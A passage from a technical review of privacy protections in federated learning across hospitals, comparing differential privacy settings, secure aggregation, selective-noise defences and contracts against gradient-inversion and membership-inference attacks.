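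Patients who attend several hospitals are harder to protect. Each hospital's guarantee covers only its own records, so the epsilons add up for someone treated at two hospitals. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each person has at most one record in the whole federation. *The Local Model*, from the documentation of the OpenDP differential privacy software project, describes a similar difficulty with taxi customers. A guarantee for each user account hardly protects someone who opens a new account for every trip, though it protects a person with one account well. A patient registered under a different number at each hospital has much the same problem, and the hospitals can't easily find such patients without comparing the identities they wanted to keep separate.

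Hospital-level protection hides everything a hospital contributes, including whether it took part. It is common for phones, where each participant is one person. For hospitals it requires much more noise relative to the signal, because the noise has to hide one participant among five instead of one patient among thousands. Suppose each hospital clips its whole update to length $C$ and the server adds noise with a multiplier of 1 to the sum of the five. For a model with a million parameters, the noise in the average is then up to $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}/5 = 200$ times as long as the longest possible signal. With record-level protection and a batch of 1,000, the noise was as long as the signal.

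A multiplier of 1 would also be far too small. Liu and colleagues point out that all hospitals usually take part in every round, so hospital-level protection gets no benefit from sampling. Over 100 rounds, an epsilon of 1 with a delta of 0.00001 requires a multiplier of about 37. The noise would then be about 7,500 times as long as the signal, and no realistic amount of training would produce a useful model.

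Liu and colleagues also doubt that hospitals need this protection, since the law mainly concerns patients and may even require hospitals to disclose that they took part. *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (2024) likewise argues for protecting each record, and adds that the usual form of hospital-level protection still lets the server see exact updates.

Record-level and patient-level guarantees limit what an update reveals about one person, but updates that fully satisfy them can still leak information about a hospital's patients as a group. For example, an attacker may be able to infer the share of hospital A's patients who have drug-resistant tuberculosis, because that share depends on hundreds of people.

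## The case for less noise, or for other protections

Differential privacy requires the same noise whether the server's operator is a stranger or a long-time partner of the other hospitals. Some researchers and federation operators think this needlessly reduces accuracy when a few known hospitals train together. They would rather hide each hospital's update with cryptography, add noise only where an attack would succeed, or rely on contracts. Others are looking for ways to keep the formal guarantee with less noise.

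### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the hospitals' updates to train the shared model, and secure aggregation gives it only that sum. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the masked updates.

Suppose three hospitals' updates for one parameter are 4, 7 and 12. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 100, so 123 becomes 23 and −96 becomes 4.

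| Hospital | Update | Mask of A and B | Mask of A and C | Mask of B and C | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +61 | +20 | | 85 |
| B | 7 | −61 | | +88 | 34 |
| C | 12 | | −20 | −88 | 4 |
| Sum | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 |

The server can't recover hospital A's update of 4 from 85, because the random masks made every number from 0 to 99 equally likely. A real protocol does the same for millions of parameters, with a much larger range of numbers. Each hospital multiplies its update by its weight in the average before masking it.

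The masks cancel exactly, so the only loss of accuracy comes from rounding when hospitals convert their parameters to whole numbers. For a master's dissertation, *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI*, Hoang (2025) trained a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease on 3D brain scans. With three simulated hospitals, accuracy was 79.2% with ordinary federated averaging and 78.2% with secure aggregation. With four, the figures were 78.6% and 76.4%. These gaps may be due to chance, because the test set had only 100 scans and results varied by two to three percentage points between runs.

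Secure aggregation mostly makes a federation harder to run. In their literature review *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026) rate its effect on accuracy as low and the complexity it adds as medium. Hospitals have to manage cryptographic keys, and if one drops out in the middle of a round, its partners' masks no longer cancel. The federation then needs a rule for whether to continue, wait or start again. The coordinator also can't see individual updates, which makes it hard to follow Gorkhali and Shrestha's recommendation to pause a hospital that repeatedly sends abnormal ones.

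Secure aggregation still reveals the sum. With two hospitals, each can subtract its own update and obtain the other's. If only A and B took part in the example, the sum would be 11, and A would know that B sent 7. In the radiotherapy project between Heidelberg and Utrecht, masks wouldn't have kept Heidelberg's parameters from Utrecht. Hoang therefore used secure aggregation only with three or more hospitals, but two out of three can still obtain the third's update if they collude.

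Summing gradients from more hospitals does make reconstruction harder. If five hospitals each send the gradient of a batch of 50, the sum resembles the gradient of a batch of 250. At about that size, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack failed to recover most of the images. However, the attack on text by Shrikanth and colleagues starts from the combined model that every participant receives, so masks don't prevent it.

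An active server can get around the masks if the hospitals don't compare what it sends them. The server could send ordinary parameters to hospital E, and send hospitals A to D parameters for which no neuron in the first layer ever fires. The first-layer gradients in the sum would then all come from hospital E, and the server could attack them as if there were no masks. Hospitals can prevent this by checking that they all received the same model, for instance by comparing short digital fingerprints of their copies.

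Secure aggregation doesn't stop membership inference either. The finished model is the same with or without masks, so an attack that needs only the model, such as the one Knolle and colleagues used, works just as well. Masks do hinder FedMIA, which compares one hospital's update with the others'. The server could still test a scan against the sum of the updates, but the signal would be fainter, and a match would show only that one of the hospitals had trained on the scan. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging*, also point out that secure aggregation leaves the shared model exposed and doesn't protect against hospitals that collude.

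Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up encrypted updates without decrypting them, has the same gap once anyone decrypts the result. Gorkhali and Shrestha rate its complexity as very high.

Noise can complement secure aggregation, in which masks hide each hospital's update, by limiting what the sum of the updates and the model reveal about one patient. The masks also let hospitals split the noise between them, so each adds only part of it. In 2021 Kaissis and colleagues combined secure aggregation with DP-SGD in PriMIA, an open-source system that they tested on chest X-rays. PriMIA can also run the finished model on encrypted data, so a hospital can get a prediction without showing anyone the image.

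### Noise placed where the leak is

Some images leak much more than others. Zheng and colleagues ran Hatamizadeh's attack on 100 chest X-rays and 100 retinal photographs, one image at a time. Most rebuilt X-rays had an SSIM of 0.5 to 0.6, while the retinal images ranged from below 0.1 to just above 0.6. Noise strong enough to protect the most exposed image is more than the others need, so several groups have tried to apply it more selectively. Only one of the four defences below is claimed to be differentially private, and its proof has serious gaps. The other three are supported only by tests against known attacks.

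In *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025) have each hospital simulate an attack on its own data before it sends an update. The hospital first does a trial round of training on a batch of images. An image generator, called the shadow model, then tries to rebuild the images from the resulting gradient and batch-normalisation statistics. The hospital adds noise to the original images, using more where the rebuilt image is close to the original and less in the areas that the diagnostic model relies on most. It then trains on the noisy images and sends the update.

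They tested this with nine simulated hospitals and ResNet18. The table gives the results for chest X-rays. A lower SSIM means a worse reconstruction.

| Defence | F1 of the model | SSIM, attack with an image generator | SSIM, gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.978 | 0.486 | 0.531 |
| Noise on the gradients | 0.860 | 0.464 | 0.531 |
| Shadow defence | 0.967 | 0.286 | 0.384 |

The shadow defence lowered F1 by about one point, while noise on the gradients lowered it by twelve and hardly changed the SSIM. The comparison overstates the shadow defence's advantage, though, because both attacks also used the batch-normalisation statistics, which noise on the gradients doesn't cover. A hospital that used DP-SGD properly would have to replace the batch-normalisation layers.

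The protection is also weakest in the areas the model relies on for its diagnosis, where a patient might most want it. Gradient matching still reached an SSIM of 0.59 there, compared with 0.80 without any defence. When Jiang, Ma and Yang stopped sparing these areas, F1 fell by another two points and the reconstructed images got worse. They conclude that their method meets the requirements for anonymisation in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This doesn't follow from their tests, which covered only reconstruction.

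Jiang, Firouzi and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks for Biomedical Images via Learnable Data Perturbation*, add noise inside the network instead. The first layers turn an image into a list of features, the hospital adds random numbers to those features, and the last layers make the diagnosis from the result. During training, a decoder tries to rebuild the image from the noisy features. The rest of the network learns to classify well while making the decoder fail, by minimising

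$$\ell_{\text{class}} + \alpha\,|r|,$$

where $\ell_{\text{class}}$ is the usual loss, $r$ is the correlation between the image and the decoder's copy, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty.

On images of blood cells, Geiping's attack achieved a PSNR of only 6.0 to 6.6 decibels against this defence, while the model stayed about 90% accurate. Against DP-SGD with very little noise, the PSNR was 10.4. Adding more noise lowered it to 6.6 to 6.8 but also reduced accuracy. The images measured 28 by 28 pixels, far smaller than a real scan, and this was the only attack tested. The hospital also sends the gradient without clipping or noise, so there is no limit on what a different attack could extract. Jiang, Firouzi and Chakrabarty acknowledge that attackers can learn how a defence works after some rounds of training, and leave this to future work.

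Of these defences, only Zheng and colleagues' sensitivity-aware differential privacy claims a guarantee. Each hospital attacks its own images to measure how well each can be rebuilt, then divides a total epsilon among them, giving the most exposed images the smallest shares and therefore the most noise. If three images have SSIM scores of 0.88, 0.65 and 0.47, the first gets the smallest share. The results below come from a test with ten simulated hospitals, using chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients and healthy people.

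| Stated epsilon | Accuracy, PriMIA | Accuracy, sensitivity-aware | SSIM, PriMIA | SSIM, sensitivity-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The gain in accuracy is large at an epsilon of 1 and small at 10, the only setting at which either model was much use. At that setting the rebuilt images were nearly as good as without any defence. (Each batch contained a single image, which favours the attacker. With batches of 32, both methods leaked less.)

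Zheng and colleagues' proof of their privacy guarantee is invalid. They add up the epsilons of different images, but privacy losses add up when training reuses the *same* record, and they don't count the repeated training rounds. The proof also ignores that the noise on each image depends on how exposed the hospital's other images are, so removing one patient changes the noise for everyone. An epsilon of 10 divided among 1,000 images leaves about 0.01 for each, which by the simple Gaussian formula requires noise with a standard deviation more than 480 times the clipping bound. A model couldn't reach 90% accuracy with that much noise, so the experiments must have used far less. Giving exposed patients more protection may still be a sound idea, but the stated epsilons shouldn't be compared with those of ordinary DP-SGD.

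Sáinz-Pardo Díaz, Athanasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-privacy-inspired noise calibration in federated learning*, start from a different variant of the definition. In metric privacy, the limit on how much the probability of a result may change is $e^{\varepsilon d}$ instead of $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two inputs. Similar inputs are hard to tell apart, and very different ones are easier. Here a trusted server adds noise to the combined model in each round, and $d$ is the largest distance between any two hospitals' models. For clipping bound $C$, noise multiplier $\sigma$ and $N$ hospitals, the noise has standard deviation

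$$\frac{\sigma C}{N d}.$$

Four simulated hospitals trained a network to grade Alzheimer's disease from brain MRI images. When the hospitals had equal shares of the data, accuracy with federated averaging was 92.9% without noise, 88.1% with ordinary noise and 90.5% with scaled noise. With unequal shares, the figures were 93.3%, 87.8% and 92.7%.

It isn't clear why the scaling works. According to the article's text, a distance above 1 leads to more noise, but the formula divides by the distance, which gives less. If the formula is right, a hospital with very unusual patients reduces the noise for the whole federation just when its participation is easiest to detect. Both versions also added very little noise. With a noise multiplier of 0.01 for 20 rounds, the standard accounting for Gaussian noise gives an epsilon of about 100,000, so even the ordinary noise provided no useful privacy guarantee.

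Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and colleagues report no epsilon. They argue that testing with a real attack is more informative in practice, because it measures what an attacker can infer rather than a theoretical worst case. Their attacker is a hospital that wants to know whether another hospital took part and already has a tenth of that hospital's training data. After one round without noise, the shared model's loss on the target hospital's data was 15% higher than its average loss. The gap was 35% with ordinary noise and 33% with scaled noise. They read the larger gap as better protection, but the target took part in all these runs, so the figures don't show how often the attacker would guess correctly.

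The general argument for testing defences against attacks is stronger than the evidence from this particular test. At an epsilon of 10 or more, the formal guarantee rules out almost no attacks, so only experiments can show how much protection the noise gives in practice. However, experiments can't replace the guarantee, because they cover only known attacks.

### Less noise for the same guarantee

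In DP-SGD, the noise grows relative to the signal with the square root of the number of trained parameters, so a hospital can reduce it by training fewer of them. Suppose one layer of a network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so a million weights. An adapter leaves those weights unchanged and adds the product of a 1,000-by-4 matrix and a 4-by-1,000 matrix. The hospital trains only the 8,000 numbers in these two matrices. Since $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000/8{,}000}$ is about 11, the length of the noise vector falls by a factor of about 11 for the same epsilon. However, an adapter can change the model only in limited ways, which may not be enough if the original network learned from very different images.

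Adapters need a good network to start from, usually one trained on public data. Weights trained on public data contain nothing about the hospitals' patients, so starting from them uses none of the privacy budget. It also shortens training, which lowers epsilon at the same noise level.

Pretrained weights can increase leakage when training has no privacy guarantee. Jiang, Ma and Yang note that a model starting from such weights leaks more in the early rounds, because its gradients are more sensitive to individual images and its batch-normalisation statistics settle sooner. DP-SGD's guarantee holds for any starting weights, but a hospital that adds too little noise for that guarantee to be meaningful is still exposed to the extra leakage from a pretrained model.

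Larger batches often do little to reduce the accuracy loss from noise. If the number of passes over the data stays fixed, a batch four times as large halves the noise in each step, but the hospital takes only a quarter as many steps. Over the whole training, the signal and the accumulated noise both shrink to a quarter, so their ratio stays the same. A higher learning rate makes up for the missing steps without changing this ratio. Larger batches help more when the noise multiplier is small, because epsilon then rises much faster than the simple formula predicts, and a larger batch lets the hospital use a larger multiplier. Small hospitals can't increase their batch size much, since a batch can't exceed the number of patients, which is 500 for Hospital E in the tuberculosis example.

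Another option is to change the noise during training. Early gradients are long and can tolerate a lot of noise, while the small corrections near the end are easily drowned out. This keeps the guarantee if the hospital fixes the schedule in advance and counts every round. When a hospital uses all its records in each round, the total privacy loss depends on

$$\sum_t \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2},$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the noise multiplier in round $t$. With a multiplier of 10 for 100 rounds, the sum is 1. If the hospital doubles the multiplier to 20 for the first 50 rounds, they use up only 0.125, and it can lower the multiplier to about 7.6 for the other 50. Even with unlimited noise in the first half, the multiplier in the second half couldn't go below 7.1. An honest schedule of this kind can therefore cut the late noise by at most 29%.

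Hoang reports a bigger improvement of 5 to 7 percentage points over fixed noise "under equivalent privacy budgets". The table shows the accuracy with two hospitals. A model trained on pooled data without noise reached 78.6%.

| Stated epsilon | Fixed noise | Adaptive noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.2% | 60.8% |
| 500 | 70.2% | 75.6% |
| 1,000 | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| 2,000 | 75.6% | 80.4% |

The privacy budgets are equal only in the first round. After that, the adaptive method raises epsilon every round up to a ceiling and reduces the noise on some groups of parameters to as little as a tenth of the standard amount. The adaptive model was therefore trained with less noise and a weaker privacy guarantee, which could explain the whole gain. Hoang acknowledges that the growing budget may weaken privacy overall, but didn't add up the privacy loss over the 100 rounds.

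All these budgets are also far too large to give anyone formal protection. An epsilon of 100 allows a probability to change by a factor of about $10^{43}$ in a single round. In the dissertation, the loss sometimes fell and then rose with the two larger budgets, which shows that fixed noise does the most harm late in training. But the results don't show that a hospital can gain five points of accuracy at the same level of privacy.

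### Contracts and trust

Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, nine of them in healthcare. Most work in federations that do not rely on any of these techniques alone. All 21 said their projects run under legal contracts between organisations that already have a relationship. The contracts cover the training procedure, the data each member must provide, who may use the model, and the penalties for a breach. Every working system had one trusted coordinator, usually the member that led the consortium, which combined the updates and handled the paperwork.

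Some interviewees described ongoing work on differential privacy and homomorphic encryption, while others considered these techniques unnecessary for their purposes. To convince partners, they put more weight on transparency, accreditation and clear rules about who decides what. But one researcher wanted more technical evidence and said that confidence would come from testing different values of epsilon and the clipping bound.

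Privacy rules still caused a lot of trouble, because state laws differ within the United States, international projects face several sets of rules at once, and each organisation's legal team has to approve the project. Within an organisation, some people like federated learning because it may get around legal limits on sharing data, and others resist it for the same reason. Relying on a coordinator can also make cryptography harder to introduce. One interviewee in finance found that outside partners wanted to deal only with the coordinator, and saw this as an obstacle to secure computation.

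Identifiable hospitals under contract have much more to lose from an attack than an anonymous phone user does. This is a good reason to worry less about active attacks, which leave traces in the model, but a weaker reason to worry less about an honest-but-curious server. The partners would not notice someone copying the updates and analysing them privately, and a penalty deters only people who expect to be caught. Contracts also don't bind a thief who breaks into the server. Kuo and colleagues similarly write that contracts add no defence against attacks, only a legal means of retaliation and enough trust to go ahead. A contract could at least require the coordinator to delete each update after use, which would leave less to steal.

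A contract also does not settle whether hospitals may share the information at all, which was the regulator's question in the Swedish heart-failure pilot.

Hospitals can combine these protections. Gorkhali and Shrestha recommend encrypted connections for every federation, secure aggregation to limit what the server can access, and differential privacy where an organisation needs a formal guarantee.

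| Method | What it hides, and from whom | Accuracy cost | Remaining guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Each hospital's update, from the server and the partners | Rounding only; 1 to 2 points in Hoang's tests, possibly by chance | Cryptographic, for single updates only. Fails with two hospitals, or if all but one collude |
| Secure aggregation with DP-SGD, as in PriMIA | Single updates from the server, and individual records from everyone | The cost of the noise | Differential privacy at the stated epsilon |
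| Shadow defence | Details of images, from a server that tries to rebuild them | About 1 point of F1 | None; tests against reconstruction attacks |
| Noise on internal features | Details of images, from a server that tries to rebuild them | Model about 90% accurate on small images | None; tests against one reconstruction attack |
| Sensitivity-aware noise | Mainly the most exposed images, from the server | Accuracy of 0.59 at a stated epsilon of 1, and 0.90 at 10 | Claimed, but the proof has gaps |
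| Noise scaled to the distance between models | A hospital's participation, from its partners; the server sees everything | 0.6 to 2.4 points with federated averaging | None |
| Public starting weights, adapters, larger batches | The same as DP-SGD | Usually less than DP-SGD alone | Differential privacy in full |
| Noise that changes over the rounds | The same as DP-SGD | Somewhat less than with fixed noise | Differential privacy, if the schedule is fixed in advance and every round counts |
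| Contracts | Nothing | None | Legal penalties, if someone discovers the breach |

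## How much noise stops which attack

How much noise a hospital needs depends on the attack it wants to stop. Noise that prevents an attacker from reconstructing a scan may still let them tell whether the scan was in the training data, which is called membership inference. People who recommend an epsilon of 1 usually want to prevent membership inference, while those who accept an epsilon in the billions are concerned with reconstruction.

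### A limit on membership inference

The limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition of differential privacy. As before, let $S$ be the set of updates that lead an attacker to answer yes, this patient's record was in the training data. $D$ is the data with the record and $D'$ the same data without it. The true-positive rate (TPR), the chance of a correct yes, is $\Pr[M(D) \in S]$. The false-positive rate (FPR), the chance of a wrong yes, is $\Pr[M(D') \in S]$. The definition limits the one in terms of the other:

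$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \text{FPR} + \delta$$

The definition also covers the updates that lead to a no. Applying it to those, with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, gives another limit, which matters when epsilon is large:

$$\text{TPR} \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \text{FPR} - \delta)$$

Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, including the 500 patients of hospital E in the tuberculosis example, and accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attacker then wrongly names about 10 people. The table shows, for a delta of 0.00001, how many of the 500 patients the attacker can correctly name.

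| Epsilon | Highest TPR under the two limits | Correct names, at most | Highest TPR against Gaussian noise | Correct names, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 1 | 0.24% | 1 |
| 5 | 15% | 74 | 2.4% | 12 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 500 | 8% | 39 |

At an epsilon of 8, the two limits are too loose to be useful because they have to hold for every procedure that satisfies the definition, including some that leak far more than Gaussian noise does. The last two columns assume that the hospital adds Gaussian noise once, in the smallest amount that meets the stated epsilon and delta. This noise also satisfies many other pairs of epsilon and delta, which together restrict the attacker more than the stated pair alone does. Even so, at an epsilon of 8, about four in five of the people the attacker names could be real patients of hospital E.

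Attackers usually do worse than this in practice, because the definition assumes an extremely well-informed one. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, describe an attacker who knows the training procedure and every record but one, and has two candidates for the missing record. Without any randomness in training, this attacker could train a model on each candidate and see which model matches the real one. A real server doesn't have the other patients' records, so it has to estimate what the update would have been without the patient. The worst case also assumes that the patient's gradient reaches the clipping bound at every step, but many patients' gradients are shorter.

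A hospital shouldn't count on this gap for every patient. Knolle and colleagues' attack identified a few people almost every time. These people may be close to the worst case, and only the bound protects them regardless of what the attacker knows.

### How much the attacker already knows

An attacker may have to extract several million bits to rebuild an image, but a membership attack needs only one (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2023, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*).

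Balle and colleagues proved a limit on reconstruction for an attacker who knows every record but one. Let $\kappa$ be the chance that this attacker's best guess would be close enough to the missing record without seeing the model at all. If training satisfies differential privacy with a delta of zero, seeing the model raises that chance to at most

$$\kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}.$$

Balle and colleagues prove a similar limit for Gaussian noise, which always has a delta above zero. The protection depends heavily on $\kappa$. If the attacker has $N$ equally likely candidates for the record, an older result they quote gives a slightly tighter limit: the chance of picking the right one is at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(N + e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$.

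| Equally likely candidates | Epsilon of 1 | Epsilon of 8 | Epsilon of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 99.97% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.27% | 75% | almost 100% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| 1 trillion | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.05% |

When the attacker has only two candidates to choose between, reconstruction is the same task as membership inference, and stopping it requires just as small an epsilon. A partner hospital is in this position if it knows a patient's age, sex and laboratory values and wants only the diagnosis. Tabular patient data will often fall in the upper rows.

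For images, the chance of a correct blind guess can be far below the bottom row. If the attacker knows only that a record is a list of $d$ numbers with a length of at most 1, the chance of guessing it to within a distance of one half is at most $2^{-d}$. A chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 numbers, so even an epsilon of 30,000 would leave such an attacker almost no chance. Anyone attacking a hospital would know more than that about X-rays. They could use a diffusion model trained on public scans to rule out nearly all of those possible images, and if they only want to know whether there is a tumour, they have just two candidates to choose between. Balle and colleagues call the choice of what counts as a successful reconstruction a policy question. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) adds that the limit is not very informative by itself, because it depends so much on the data and on how one measures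 success. A 5% chance of reconstruction is alarming if a blind guess would succeed once in a million tries, but not if it would succeed 4% of the time.

In Balle and colleagues' experiments, the attacker trained a network to turn a finished model's parameters into the one training image the attacker lacked. The network recovered handwritten digits and small photographs from models with up to 100,000 parameters. The attack failed even at values of epsilon much too large to prevent membership inference. It worked much better when the attacker knew the model's starting parameters, as every member of a federation does.

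*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) finds that two training procedures with the same epsilon can differ in how well they resist reconstruction. It derives limits on the success of reconstruction attacks from the settings of DP-SGD itself, and presents attacks that come close to those limits. The limits therefore overstate the risk only slightly, at least for an attacker as strong as the proofs assume.

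### Epsilons in the billions

The strongest case for very weak guarantees is the published version of Ziller's study, *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024). It compares three attackers:

- The worst-case attacker already has the target image and can interfere with the training.
- The relaxed attacker doesn't have the image, but has a method that either rebuilds it perfectly or fails, and must decide which has happened.
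- The realistic attacker is an active server that chooses the model and training settings, including a batch size of one, but knows nothing about the contents of the images.

Ziller and colleagues calculated upper limits for the worst-case and relaxed attackers. For the realistic attacker, they ran published attacks that recover an image exactly from an unprotected gradient, and counted an image as reconstructed if its SSIM was above 0.8.

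The experiments used 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images with 165 labels, about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions that the model sorted by urgency, and 131 CT scans on which it outlined the liver and its tumours. The radiology and skin-lesion scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The liver scan score measures how well the predicted tumour outline overlaps the true one, with 1 again being perfect.

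| Images | Epsilon | Model's score | Worst case, at most | Relaxed, at most | Realistic, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 1 | 0.65 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Radiology | 8 | 0.69 | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Radiology | 10¹² | 0.71 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Radiology | No noise | 0.72 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Skin | 1 | 0.16 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Skin | 8 | 0.37 | 1.2% | 0.04% | 0% |
| Skin | 10⁹ | 0.52 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
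| Skin | No noise | 0.52 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Liver tumours | 1 | 0.01 | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Liver tumours | 8 | 0.03 | 18% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Liver tumours | 10⁹ | 0.30 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Liver tumours | No noise | 0.28 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Noise set to an epsilon of a billion stopped every realistic attack and did not measurably reduce accuracy on the two small datasets. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent. The table also shows that epsilon alone is a poor measure of privacy risk, since at an epsilon of 8 the worst-case limit was 0.04% for the large radiology collection and 18% for the 131 liver scans.

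The noise was substantial even at an epsilon of a billion. In the attack on the skin images, the noise multiplier was 0.02. The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so in a model with a million parameters, this multiplier gives noise about 20 times as long as the longest gradient that clipping allows. An attacker who tries to reconstruct an image from a single gradient with this much noise sees mostly noise.

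Epsilon is still very large because the definition allows for attackers who do better than this. An attacker who already has the picture can test the gradient for that pattern alone. If a server isolates the same patient in 400 rounds, it can average the results, which shrinks the noise by a factor of 20. Ziller and colleagues used published attacks designed for exact gradients, and an attack designed for noisy ones could do better. Wang and colleagues have since claimed that their diffusion-model attack, GradInvDiff, withstands noise.

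Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks may come closer to the theoretical limits, and they warn against treating their results as permission to use any epsilon. In their tests, protection began to fail at an epsilon of 10¹⁵, where the server rebuilt 39% of the liver scans almost perfectly. Their guarantee also applies to each image rather than each patient, and some patients in the radiology collection contributed several images. Noise wasn't always the main protection, since with the real batch size of 3,328 instead of one, the server rebuilt fewer than 5% of the radiology images even without noise.

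The conclusion also depends on the judgement that membership inference has very little practical relevance because the attacker must already have the patient's record. That is hard to accept for hospitals, since an insurer or a partner hospital may well have a patient's scan without knowing that the patient belongs to a group with a certain disease. The regulator's main worry in the Swedish heart-failure pilot was an attack of this kind. An epsilon of a billion provides no guarantee against it.

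### Attacks on noisy updates

Three other studies added noise to updates and then attacked them. *In-depth Analysis of Privacy Threats in Federated Learning for Medical Data* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2024) concluded that random noise doesn't always protect medical images. *Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Noor, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Turku, found that even tiny amounts of noise can spoil reconstructions. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) found that strong noise stops its attack but makes the model less accurate. These conclusions hardly conflict, because the studies' set-ups differ so much.

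| | Das and colleagues | Noor | Badiya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Four-layer convolutional network | Shallow network with a leaking layer | Vision transformer with small trainable adapters |
| Images | Skin, chest X-ray and brain MRI, 32 by 32 pixels | Small tissue images and handwritten digits | Small photographs, 32 by 32 pixels |
| Batch | One image | 64 images per client, five clients | One image |
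| Noise | Laplace noise at "levels" of 100 to 400 | Gaussian, with multipliers from 0.001 down to 10⁻¹⁵ | Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1 |
| Stated epsilon | None | 8,310 and above, from an unsuitable formula | None |
| Attack | Gradient matching | Active server, direct calculation | Gradient matching with an image generator |
| Attack adapted to the noise | No | No | No |

Das and colleagues found that noise protected X-rays worst and skin images best. At the lowest noise level, the rebuilt X-rays had an SSIM of 0.98, the MRI scans 0.67, ordinary photographs 0.50 and the skin images 0.02. At the highest level, the X-rays still scored 0.46, while the MRI scans scored 0.07. These results don't support a general rule that medical images are harder to protect than photographs.

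Some of these numbers are also hard to believe. Without noise, the X-rays had an average SSIM of 0.55, well below the 0.98 they had with noise. Adding noise can't help the attacker that much, so the two figures probably come from different images. The SSIM of the MRI scans rose from 0.24 to 0.37 when the noise level increased from 200 to 300, which suggests that very few images were used.

Das and colleagues also ran a trained classifier on the rebuilt images, and at the highest noise level it still classified about 93% of the skin images correctly. If these were the same images that scored an SSIM of 0.01, the diagnosis could be recovered from images that hardly resembled the originals. That would be a serious leak that SSIM doesn't detect. The test doesn't show how the noise affects a model's accuracy, because nobody trained a model with it. The study also gives no clipping bound and doesn't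 relate its noise levels to epsilon, so a hospital can't use its results to choose a privacy budget.

Noor used DP-SGD and varied both the clipping bound and the noise multiplier. The results look erratic when sorted by epsilon, but follow a consistent trend when sorted by the size of the noise (the multiplier times the clipping bound). The table shows this for the tissue images. A higher LPIPS means a worse reconstruction, and Noor counts anything above 0.5 as heavily distorted.

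| Stated epsilon | Clipping bound | Standard deviation of the noise | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.31 × 10¹¹ | 10,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.001 |
| 8.31 × 10⁸ | 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.001 |
| 8.31 × 10⁸ | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.36 |
| 8.31 × 10⁵ | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.37 |
| 8.31 × 10⁵ | 100 | 0.001 | 0.54 |
| 8,310 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

Of two runs with the same stated epsilon of 8.31 × 10⁸, one gave an almost perfect reconstruction and the other a badly damaged one. The likely reason is that most gradients were shorter than the clipping bound, so raising the bound added noise without changing the gradients. A hospital that sets its bound too high loses accuracy without getting a smaller epsilon.

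The stated epsilons are also far too low. Noor's formula assumes that each image has a one in five chance of being in a batch, but each client trained on all 64 of its images at every step. The formula also fails when the noise multiplier is tiny. For the run with a stated epsilon of 8,310, standard accounting gives an epsilon in the tens of millions. The thesis's abstract says that reconstructions start to degrade only at extremely high noise levels, often with an epsilon well below the usual thresholds, but its tables show the opposite.

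For handwritten digits, Noor also measured accuracy, in separate runs with more data and no attack. Accuracy fell from 75% at the weakest noise to about 5% at the strongest, which is below the 10% expected from random guessing. It had already fallen to 45% when the standard deviation of the noise rose from about 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹¹, but noise that small should have no visible effect on training. Something else probably changed between the runs, so the thesis is weak evidence about the effect of noise on accuracy.

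Badiya and colleagues attacked a model that clients train only through adapters, which expose about 3.5 million numbers instead of 21 million. The server also tells clients to train an extra set of numbers that mark where each patch of the image belongs, and these leak the layout of the picture. (Badiya and colleagues call this server honest-but-curious, but one that chooses the model to help its attack is closer to an active server.)

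Without a defence, the rebuilt photographs had an SSIM of 0.79. Clipping the gradient to a norm of 4 only lowered this to 0.77. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered it to 0.31, and noise of 0.1 lowered it to 0.03. Larger batches also lowered SSIM without any noise, to 0.24 for 16 images and 0.11 for 32. Over a full training run with FedAvg, stronger noise reduced both reconstruction quality and model accuracy.

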